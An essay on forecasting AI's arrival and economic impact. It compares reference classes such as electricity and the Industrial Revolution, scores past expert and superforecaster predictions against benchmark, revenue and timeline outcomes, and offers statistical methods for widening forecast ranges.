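Economists often class AI as a general-purpose technology, one that can spread through the whole economy rather than just a few industries. Their usual example is electricity, largely because of *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) by the economic historian Paul David.

Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. By the early 1920s they provided little more than half. David attributes the delay to the way factories were set up. A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned a system of shafts and belts, and every machine had to stand near a shaft. Owners who bought an electric motor often used it just to turn the old shafts, which saved little. The big savings came when each machine had its own motor, because managers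 could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and put them in cheaper, single-storey buildings. That usually required a new factory, and few owners wanted to scrap one that still worked. David credits electric motors with about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s.

He wrote the paper because computers seemed to be doing so little for productivity, and he suggested that their gains might also come late. The gains did come late, between 1995 and 2005. This is a rare example of someone correctly using a reference class to forecast a new technology, but it is only one case.

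Applying the same delay to AI is hard because there is no agreed date to start counting from. A forty-year delay would end in 1996 if counted from the first AI conference in 1956, in 2052 if counted from 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, and in 2062 if counted from the release of ChatGPT in 2022. The cause of the delay may not apply to AI either. AI runs on computers and networks that offices already have, so they don't need to wait for a building to wear out before using it. But hospitals, courts and schools would still have to reorganise their work to get much out of AI, which they do slowly.

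Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI with a broader class that includes both electricity and the internet. They use "normal" to mean that AI will remain a tool that people control, not that it is unimportant, and they reject treating it as a separate, possibly superintelligent species. In slides with the same title, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

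*AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that this reasoning fails because AI's effects could arrive gradually without AI being continuous with past technologies. Farming spread gradually too, yet it was a radical break. The paper also objects that people who reject predictions of a radical break because earlier predictions failed could never accept that any change might exceed all previous ones. This second objection is a good reply to anyone who puts the chance of such a break at zero, but a weaker one to someone who thinks the chance is small because such breaks have been rare.

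The two sides nearly agree on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about this. It disagrees with them mainly about the longer run, so some of this dispute is between people answering different questions.

### The agricultural and industrial revolutions

Others think electricity is too small a comparison. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that AI would be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and perhaps ten times faster. Karnofsky's series *Most Important Century* explains how this might happen. Productivity could explode if people could copy human minds or build machines that do the same work.

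*Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer* argues that even the Industrial Revolution is an inadequate comparison. When machines replaced physical labor, people moved to mental work, and it is unclear what work they would move to if machines replaced that too. This is a real difference, but it applies only if AI becomes able to do nearly all mental work.

This class has only two members, so a base rate from it means very little. Two such revolutions in about 12,000 years would give any century a chance of less than 2 per cent of containing one. In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson used the same history to estimate that the farming economy grew more than a hundred times faster than the hunting economy, and the industrial economy more than a hundred times faster than the farming one. Another jump of that size would make the world economy double in days or weeks. Hanson considered this only weak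 evidence.

The Industrial Revolution was also slow. British output per person grew by well under 1 per cent a year until about 1830, some sixty years after James Watt patented his steam engine. People who compare AI to the Industrial Revolution usually expect an equally large change to happen faster, and they need a separate argument for the speed.

### Ambitious research goals

Another approach ignores AI's effects and treats it as a goal scientists have long pursued without success. Tom Davidson did this for Open Philanthropy in *Semi-informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021). He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person and at no greater cost. His central estimate was an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036.

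In the simplest version of his method, each year of research is a trial that can succeed or fail. The forecaster chooses a probability $p$ that the first year would have succeeded, then lowers it as failures accumulate. After $n$ years of failure, the chance of success within the next $m$ years is

$$P = \frac{m}{\frac{1}{p} - 1 + n + m}$$

To choose $p$, Davidson looked at how often scientists had achieved other ambitious goals, how often a technology had transformed society, and how long famous mathematical conjectures had stayed open. He settled on about 1 in 300. By 2020 there had been 64 years of failure since 1956, so the chance of success in the 16 years to 2036 was 16/379, or about 4 per cent. His estimate rose to 8 per cent mainly because he also ran versions that counted researchers' work and computing power as trials, and both were growing fast.

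The result depends mostly on $p$. A first-year chance of 1 in 100 gives 9 per cent, and 1 in 1,000 gives 1.5 per cent. The formula also leaves out everything about AI research except that it hasn't yet succeeded. Recalculated at the end of 2026, it gives 2.6 per cent for the remaining ten years, which is lower than in 2020 even though AI has improved enormously. Davidson meant it as a starting point for someone who had not yet looked at the technology, and it is not enough for a forecast on its own. Karnofsky did consider the technology, mainly by comparing AI's computing power with that of brains, and in *Most Important Century* he gave transformative AI more than a 10 per cent chance by 2036 and about 50 per cent by 2060.

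### No class at all

Some people think every comparison fails, because no earlier technology could do the research to improve itself. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, some experts expect this ability to cause an explosion of AI capabilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models, likewise calls AGI unprecedented and historical analogies "of limited value".

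Using a technology to improve itself is not entirely new. Engineers have used computers to design computer chips for half a century, and chips improved at a fairly steady rate, partly because each improvement was harder to find than the last. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) cites an estimate that research productivity across the economy halves about every 13 years. AI that doubled the amount of useful research every year would easily outpace that decline if the decline stayed at the same rate, but it would probably speed up, because faster research would use up the easy ideas sooner. Whether progress would speed up or slow down depends on which effect is stronger, and the record of human researchers doesn't settle how AI researchers would do.

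A forecaster who rejects every reference class still needs a starting estimate. Someone who expects an explosion has to say how likely it is. One base rate they could use is how often confident arguments for unprecedented events have turned out to be right, though nobody has measured it well.

### Was AI unanticipated?

Experts have long paid attention to AI, whereas people often cite the internet and mobile phones to show that experts are surprised by what they ignore. Fisher and Severini trace predictions of runaway technological progress back to the historian Henry Adams, who wrote in 1909 that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The computer scientist Vernor Vinge argued in 1983 that machines would surpass human intelligence, and by 1993 he was also arguing that competition would drive people to build them as fast as they could.

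In 1980, hardly anyone was forecasting that most adults would own a mobile phone. AI, by contrast, has had decades of attention, and many of the dates forecast for it were too early. A forecaster who scales up today's AI forecasts because the mobile phone forecasts were too low is therefore correcting for neglect that AI has not had.

But people can anticipate a technology and still miss its effects, as internet forecasters missed the boom in parcel deliveries. Predictions about AI have long been mostly about whether machines will match human intelligence, and much less about what ordinary people will do with machines that fall somewhat short of it. Fisher and Severini add that historians and social scientists have mostly stayed out of debates about long-term technological change. If these scholars are the people most likely to foresee social effects, the lesson about neglect still applies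 to forecasts of AI's effects, though not to forecasts of its arrival.

### A dispute about history

Fisher and Severini conclude that the argument over whether AI will transform society is mostly about history and how technology changes, rather than about AI itself. They divide the participants into "transformationalists" and "skeptics" and find that the two differ on three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technological progress will accelerate, stay steady or stagnate.

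Ray Kurzweil and Theodore Modis have long disagreed about technological progress. Kurzweil sees it as exponential, while Modis thinks that growth curves always level off. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to settle at around 72 per cent, but in the United States it is now above 90 per cent. He was right that the curve would level off but wrong about where, and demographers made the same mistake about fertility.

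Their conclusion comes from reading what people on both sides have written, so it doesn't measure how much of the disagreement is about history. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey of forecasters, gives it some support. It found that experts disagree about those effects mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will progress.

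Fisher and Severini go too far in suggesting that the questions may never be fully answerable. By 2026 AI systems were producing original proofs of problems on which mathematicians had spent years, which refuted one of the sceptical arguments they report, that AI trained on human work cannot do better than people. The proofs didn't settle what AI will do to society.

### Asking experts to rank AI

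The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from AI companies (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). It asked them how large AI's net impact on human society would be by the end of 2040 compared with past technologies, using a scale from a book by the forecaster Nate Silver.

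The question was first asked in mid-2025 and repeated in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the newer answers. Superforecasters are people who have been highly accurate in forecasting tournaments.

| Level | Technology of the... | Examples | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 7 | month, year or decade | A leading windshield wiper, the VCR, credit cards | 30% | 34.5% |
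| 8 | century | Electricity, automobiles | 35% | 34% |
| 9 | millennium | Agriculture, the Industrial Revolution | 24% | 23% |
| 10 | epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

Among people who answered both times, the average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The general public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

The impact the experts expect depends heavily on the extreme cases, which the average level doesn't show. In *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, Zvi quotes Silver's explanation that the scale is logarithmic, like the one for earthquakes. If each level means ten times the impact of the one below, and everything under level 8 is counted as level 7, the experts' probabilities imply an expected impact about 138 times that of a level 7 technology. That corresponds to level 9.1. About four-fifths of the expected impact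 comes from the 11 per cent chance of level 10.

The question's wording also mixes size with speed. Eighteen years after Edison's first power stations, electricity had hardly changed American factories, so it would have ranked well below level 8 in 1900. An expert who thinks AI will follow electricity's path exactly should give a low answer for 2040. Those who chose level 8 expect AI to reach an impact like electricity's much faster. The organisers consider the question inherently subjective, so they will never score the answers. The answers are a useful record of which comparisons experts favour, but they can't show whether the experts are right.

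### Choosing and weighting the classes

A forecaster can use several classes at once by giving each a weight, with the weights adding up to 1:

$$P(\text{event}) = \sum_i w_i \, P(\text{event} \mid \text{class } i)$$

Choosing a reference class starts with a precise question, because the question determines which classes are relevant. Davidson's class, for example, is about when AGI will arrive, so it is little help in forecasting how many people will use chatbots next year. Suppose the question is whether AI will raise annual American productivity growth by one percentage point from 2031 to 2040.

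Next, the forecaster lists the classes and the features that would make AI resemble each one. AI resembles phones if people use it mainly for their own convenience. It resembles electricity if firms have to reorganise before they gain much. The Industrial Revolution fits better if AI replaces a basic input to most work. None of the three fits if AI does most of the research that improves AI. Writing these features down before choosing the weights makes the forecaster less likely to pick a class for its appealing answer.

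Each class then needs its own probability of much faster growth within a decade. Computers produced such growth in one of roughly their first five decades, which suggests about 20 per cent. But it came in the last of the five, and AI is young, so 10 per cent may be fairer. Phones and the early Industrial Revolution suggest that a quick gain is less likely, perhaps 5 per cent each. The 60 per cent for AI that speeds up its own development is a guess with no historical basis. The table shows the result for three imaginary forecasters.

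| Class | Chance of the event | Sceptic's weight | Undecided | Believer's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones and social media | 5% | 30% | 20% | 5% |
| General-purpose technologies | 10% | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Industrial Revolution | 5% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| AI that speeds up its own development | 60% | 5% | 25% | 60% |
| **Forecast** | | **10%** | **21%** | **39%** |

The forecaster should publish the whole range and explain what causes it. Here, nearly all of the range comes from the last class, self-improving AI. Moving ten points of weight from phones to electricity raises the forecast by half a point, while moving ten points from electricity to self-improving AI raises it by five points. Halving the guess of 60 per cent would also cut the believer's forecast from 39 to 21 per cent. For this question, it is therefore much more useful to find out how much AI speeds up AI research than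 to argue about whether AI is more like phones or electricity.

If a forecaster gives every class of past change equal weight, the result depends on how they draw up the list. Counting smartphones, search engines and social media as three classes instead of one triples their combined weight relative to each other class, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about AI.

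## How forecasts of AI have done so far

Early AI forecasters expected progress too soon. In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the first AI researchers, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating AI within a generation. Simon's deadline passed in 1985, so he was at least 41 years early, and the generation Minsky allowed had passed by the late 1990s. Forecasters in the 2020s have mostly made the opposite error, expecting new capabilities later than they came, and they have also underestimated adoption.

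### What AI can do

AI researchers forecast fairly well in 2016, when the research group AI Impacts asked them when machines would manage each of a list of narrow tasks. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* reports that the researchers expected machines to manage nine of the tasks by early 2023, and that machines had managed ten. The researchers were wrong about many individual tasks, but these errors mostly cancelled out in the total. Their Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), was 0.21, compared with 0.25 for someone who always said 50 per cent.

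Forecasters did worse once language models began to improve quickly. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. So far 38 of its 172 questions have answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. The table shows the probability each group gave to four AI results that occurred.

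| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Events with a 10 per cent chance do happen, so how bad these forecasts were depends on how closely the four results were connected. If the results were independent, the experts' figures imply a chance of about 1 in 500 that all four would occur, and the superforecasters' figures about 1 in 32,000. But they were not independent, because better language models lay behind all four. If they were as closely connected as possible, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the least likely one, which is 1 in 12 for the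 experts and 1 in 43 for the superforecasters. The superforecasters did worse under either assumption, though four connected results may be little more evidence than a single very surprising one.

An earlier set of contests, organised by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt from 2021 to 2023, had a similar result. Sarma and colleagues recount that scores on MATH fell in "the far right tail" of what both experts and superforecasters had predicted. Steinhardt and the crowd on the forecasting website Metaculus were the best calibrated. By the second year machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low. The contests support the tournament's result less than independent evidence would, because they covered some of the same tests and years.

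People who follow AI closely did much better in a survey by the website AI Digest around the start of 2025. The 421 respondents came mostly from X and a newsletter. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The research group Epoch AI compared the respondents' median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the best scores.

| Test | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Actual |
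|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Three of the starting scores soon went out of date. OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24 per cent on FrontierMath, which made the question much easier for respondents who answered afterwards. Even so, predicting a further rise to 40 per cent was good forecasting. On Cybench, some respondents reasoned from how hard the tasks looked without extending the trend, and some thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores.

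The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which ranked AI against electricity and agriculture, has been too cautious on the few questions resolved so far. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test, to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model reached 33 per cent just after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A commenter there noted that this was five problems out of 15. The standard error is therefore about 12 percentage points, so luck could explain some of the jump. But Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the best score at 53 per cent by the end of 2025.

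In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Superforecasters had previously expected slower progress than experts, but this time they expected AI to reach eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030.

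AI Digest's survey for 2026 covers scores at the end of the year, so nobody can grade it yet. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, made new predictions on 14 January 2026. A month later, in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she called those about software engineering "much too conservative".

The largest recent forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than a thousand AI researchers was that AI would solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of them, about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. If the solution is correct, the researchers' date was about 28 years too late. Todd had been more optimistic about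 AI than most forecasters, but gave only a 7 per cent chance of such a result by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need new ideas.

Misses like this one are overrepresented in any early count, because leaving out events that haven't happened makes forecasters look too cautious, as it did with RAND's panels. Suppose that of all the events forecast for 2040, half happen in 2030 and half in 2050. Someone who counts only the events that have happened by the end of 2030 will find that every forecaster was too cautious. The Olympiad and Millennium results have this problem. The forecasts of test scores on a fixed date don't, because they can be checked on that date whether progress is fast or slow. Those forecasts were also too low more often than too high.

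Famous people's predictions give the opposite impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the "loudest" public predictions, and only one of the five settled by September 2026 had come true. The four misses included Geoffrey Hinton's claim that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. A website's collection of loud claims will contain more overconfidence than a survey will. Todd thinks company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that things they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

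### Revenue, use and a comparison with climate technology

The AI Digest respondents were further off on revenue than on most of the tests. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, 1.9 times as much.

Some of this error was the organisers' fault. They told respondents that revenue stood at $4.7 billion, using a months-old figure for OpenAI, but Epoch AI puts it at about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. A forecast of $16 billion implies 3.4-fold growth from the lower figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion gives $21.8 billion and cuts the ratio of actual to forecast revenue to 1.4, so the bad starting point explains about half of the error on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was almost fivefold. At that rate, revenue would have passed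 $16 billion only about five months before the end of the year, so the forecast was only slightly late on adoption, even though the error looks large in dollars.

Later forecasts were low again. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and that the two had $100 billion by July. Most forecasters also expected people to use AI for 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7 per cent. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may turn out too high. He is also assessing a record that includes his own forecasts, though the revenue figures are easy to check.

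Both superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic about climate technology, so experts do not underestimate technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times that amount, and the experts' was 60 times. These errors are far larger than any of the AI revenue errors.

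Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individuals in neither group beat two simple rules, that nothing would change and that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's answers was much more accurate but still didn't beat the trend. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events, which such rules tend to predict well. The result is therefore a better reason to check forecasts against the trend than to ignore forecasters.

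### Public concern, risks and jobs

Few forecasts of AI's second-order effects have come due, and the accuracy of those that have is mixed. The AI Digest respondents expected 2 per cent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. About 0.6 per cent did, up from roughly 0.4 per cent. Epoch AI suspects that many respondents simply chose a small round number. Some who forecast much higher figures expected job losses to alarm the public.

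The respondents also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the dangers from its models. They gave a 60 per cent chance for cybersecurity and 65 per cent for models acting autonomously, and OpenAI raised both. It also raised its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, though they had given this only a 30 per cent chance. Many had argued that AI would struggle to invent new threats, but they had paid less attention to the other way a model could meet the threshold for a higher rating, by helping people with basic training create a known threat.

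Most forecasters in Todd's account expected no large effect on national income or employment by late 2026, and there hasn't been one. Their forecast was correct but easy to get right, because someone who expected AI to have no effect at all would also have been correct.

An older scenario shows the contrast between capabilities and effects more clearly. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the scenario could pass for a garbled but basically reasonable history of the following four years. Its social predictions included a great deal of AI-written propaganda. A member of his group has since acknowledged that such propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared", as Second Thoughts notes.

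### Missed dates and changed opinions

Kokotajlo and his colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. The year in the title was Kokotajlo's mode, the single year he thought most likely. His median was already 2028 because he gave some probability to much later years. Many readers took the title as a prediction, and newspapers later reported that he had delayed his forecast as if he had missed a date, though 2027 had not begun. Several articles compared the old mode with the new median, which made the change look larger than it was.

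AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists Kokotajlo's and his co-author Eli Lifland's median forecasts for when AI will be at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks. The row for April 2026 applies the shift of about a year and a half reported in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
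|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027*) | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

None of these dates has passed, so all the changes are changes of opinion. They can still reveal a fault. A forecaster who makes full use of the evidence should be unable to predict which way their own probability will move next:

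$$\mathbb{E}_t[p_{t+1}] = p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is today's probability and the left side is the average value the forecaster expects that probability to have next time. Medians need not follow this rule exactly, but a long run of changes in one direction is suspicious. Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. In 2021 he discounted the views of people in AI because he thought the field attracted those who expect rapid progress, and he probably discounted them too much. Since April 2025 his median has moved both ways.

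AI researchers more broadly have also revised their forecasts. In 2022, they estimated a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. A year later, a larger group gave the same odds for 2047. We don't yet know whether either forecast is accurate.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace they had described in *AI 2027*, and they later raised this to about 75 per cent. At a fraction $p$ of a scenario's pace, an event $T$ months into the scenario would take $T/p$ months. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65 per cent of the pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and at 75 per cent, between about August 2027 and November 2028.

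The average combines very different results. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion, while the best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5 per cent, below the scenario's 85. Second Thoughts objects that AI's speed-up of AI research was only 17 per cent of the prediction, and that test scores and data centres raise the average. The objection is serious because the whole scenario depends on this speed-up. Lifland and Kokotajlo explain that they had overestimated it at the start.

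In November 2026 that same quantity made them change their minds again. METR had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and estimated that its models' overall test score had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR also guessed that by October 2026 about 80 per cent of the extra speed came from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is roughly

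$$1 + 0.8 \times (1.9 - 1) = 1.72$$

This put events five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a speed-up by November. All the forecasters now think that AI able to replace a company's best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given a 50 per cent chance that it would arrive before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will match or beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

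The evidence for so large a change is fairly thin. METR's 95 per cent interval for the 1.9 was 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, as 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports. If the guess of 80 per cent is kept, the wider range implies a speed-up from AI of between 1.1 and 2.5. METR also removed from its public report the evidence that growth in computing power could not explain the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), other people shortened their forecasts after reading the same report, so their agreement adds little independent support.

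We will soon be able to check the new forecast, unlike most forecasts of this kind. But it assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, so it couldn't fairly be scored if governments or companies did.

### How far this resembles the older record

The errors in forecasts of AI adoption look most like those in the mobile phone forecasts of the 1990s, which were mostly too low by a factor of two or three and were made when customers were already easy to count. Nothing in the recent AI record resembles the videotex forecasts, which overestimated the number of households that would use the service by at least a factor of four. A forecast of AI revenue made before there were paying customers would be a better comparison with videotex, but the surveys began after people had started paying.

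AI forecasters have predicted advances both decades too early and decades too late, while forecasters of the internet and mobile phones were rarely far off about when the equipment would work. This may be because engineers in 1968 knew how to build a network, but nobody in 1965 knew how to build a thinking machine, and many researchers in 2024 still doubted that language models could produce original mathematics.

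These findings rest on very little data. The tournament's striking AI figures come from four questions, and the AI Digest survey covered five tests and asked one question each about revenue and public concern. Nearly all of this data covers a single, unusually fast period. The respondents were also unusual. Three-quarters of those in the AI Digest survey gave more than a 10 per cent chance that machines better than people at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the project's staff came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, but it includes only staff who agreed to share their ranks.

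### Short-run accuracy and long-run views

In the tournament, the people who predicted recent progress best did not agree about the long run. The correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Similarly, in the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected machines to surpass people by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

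Part of the reason is that people who agree about test scores can still disagree about what they mean. Lifland expects transformative AI much sooner than Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, largely because Erdil thinks high scores are weaker evidence of progress towards human-level AI than Lifland does. Forecasting next year's scores correctly cannot settle their disagreement about what those scores show.

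The lack of a correlation is also weak evidence that none exists. With only 38 questions, luck has a large effect on who looks accurate, and luck hides real relationships:

$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{q}$$

Here $q$ is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects skill. If $q$ were 0.1, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as about 0.13, which a study of 169 people could easily miss. Also, most of the 38 questions were not about AI, so the scores are weak evidence of who is good at forecasting AI.

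More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts gave it 9 per cent. If he has, the result will favour the experts' forecast by nine to one. If he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters' only slightly, because they gave that outcome a 99 per cent chance and the experts gave it 91 per cent.

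## How to adjust forecasts of AI's arrival and adoption

Past forecasts give someone who doubts a forecast date better reason to widen the range around it than to move it earlier or later. Technology forecasters have often missed dates by a lot, but they have been too early about as often as too late. AI forecasters have been decades too early in one period and decades too late in another. Adoption forecasts need different treatment because their largest errors came from misjudging where growth would stop.

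### Correcting a date

Errors in dates seem to grow roughly in proportion to how far ahead people look, so it makes more sense to multiply a forecast than to add a fixed number of years. If someone expects an event in $L$ years, the corrected middle estimate is $L e^{b}$, and the 80 per cent range is

$$L e^{b - 1.28s} \quad \text{to} \quad L e^{b + 1.28s}$$

Here $b$ is the bias, and a negative $b$ means that events tend to come sooner than forecast. The typical size of an error on a logarithmic scale is $s$. In a bell curve, 80 per cent of the area lies within 1.28 standard deviations of the middle.

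With the illustrative values $L = 4$, $b = 0$ and $s = 0.7$, the middle estimate is still four years. Since $e^{1.28 \times 0.7}$ is 2.45, the range runs from 4 ÷ 2.45 to 4 × 2.45, or about 1.6 to 9.8 years. A forecast made at the end of 2026 for the end of 2030 becomes a range from the summer of 2028 to the autumn of 2036.

An $s$ of 0.7 is at least consistent with the older record. It implies that an event falls within 30 per cent of the forecast horizon about 34 per cent of the time, and Mullins found 35 per cent. But many of the events in her sample had not happened, while the formula assumes that every event happens eventually. A forecaster who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance (another illustrative figure) that the event will never happen should multiply each probability by 0.8, which lowers the chance of arrival within 9.8 years from 90 to 72 per cent.

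### A bias from recent AI results

To estimate $b$ for AI without selecting on the outcome, we need questions whose dates were fixed in advance. The AI Digest survey for 2025 has such questions. The table shows when each quantity reached the respondents' median end-of-year forecast, as a fraction of the year. We assume that test scores rose in a straight line during 2025 and that revenue grew at a constant rate from the corrected starting figure.

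| Question | Time taken ÷ time forecast | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.94 | −0.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.27 (not reached in 2025) | +0.24 |
| Cybench | 0.57 | −0.56 |
| OSWorld | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| FrontierMath | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| Revenue of three AI companies | 0.59 | −0.53 |
| **Average** | | **−0.20** |

With $b = -0.2$ and the same $s$, a four-year forecast becomes 3.3 years, with a range from 1.3 to 8.0. The change is fairly small, and it depends on a one-year bias carrying over to four years.

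Longer AI forecasts have had far larger errors, in both directions. Simon forecast that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, and more than sixty have passed, so the natural logarithm of actual over forecast time is above +1.1. The researchers forecast thirty years for AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, and it took less than two, a logarithm of about −2.8. Averaging these errors would be a mistake because both cases were chosen for their outcomes, but they suggest that 0.7 is too small an $s$ for long-range AI forecasts.

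Forecasters also have to decide how much weight to give AI's own record and how much to give the general history of technology forecasts, for which $b$ is about 0. One way is to set

$$b = w\,b_{\text{AI}} + (1 - w)\,b_{\text{general}}, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2 / n}$$

where $\tau$ is how much the average bias differs from one field to another, $\sigma$ is the spread of single errors, and $n$ is the number of independent AI results. The weight on AI's record rises as independent results accumulate. The six results above are not independent, so suppose they are worth two. If $\tau$ and $\sigma$ are both 0.3 (illustrative, though the six errors do have a spread of about 0.3), $w$ is two-thirds and $b$ is −0.13.

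| Illustrative assumptions | Middle estimate | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| $b = 0$, $s = 0.7$ | 4.0 years | 1.6 to 9.8 |
| $b = -0.13$, $s = 0.7$ | 3.5 years | 1.4 to 8.6 |
| $b = -0.2$, $s = 0.7$ | 3.3 years | 1.3 to 8.0 |
| $b = 0$, $s = 1.0$ | 4.0 years | 1.1 to 14.4 |

Counting the six results as fully independent would move the middle estimate by less than two months, while raising $s$ from 0.7 to 1.0 would add more than four years to the top of the range. The width of the range therefore matters much more here than the weighting of the two records.

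### When to widen and not shift

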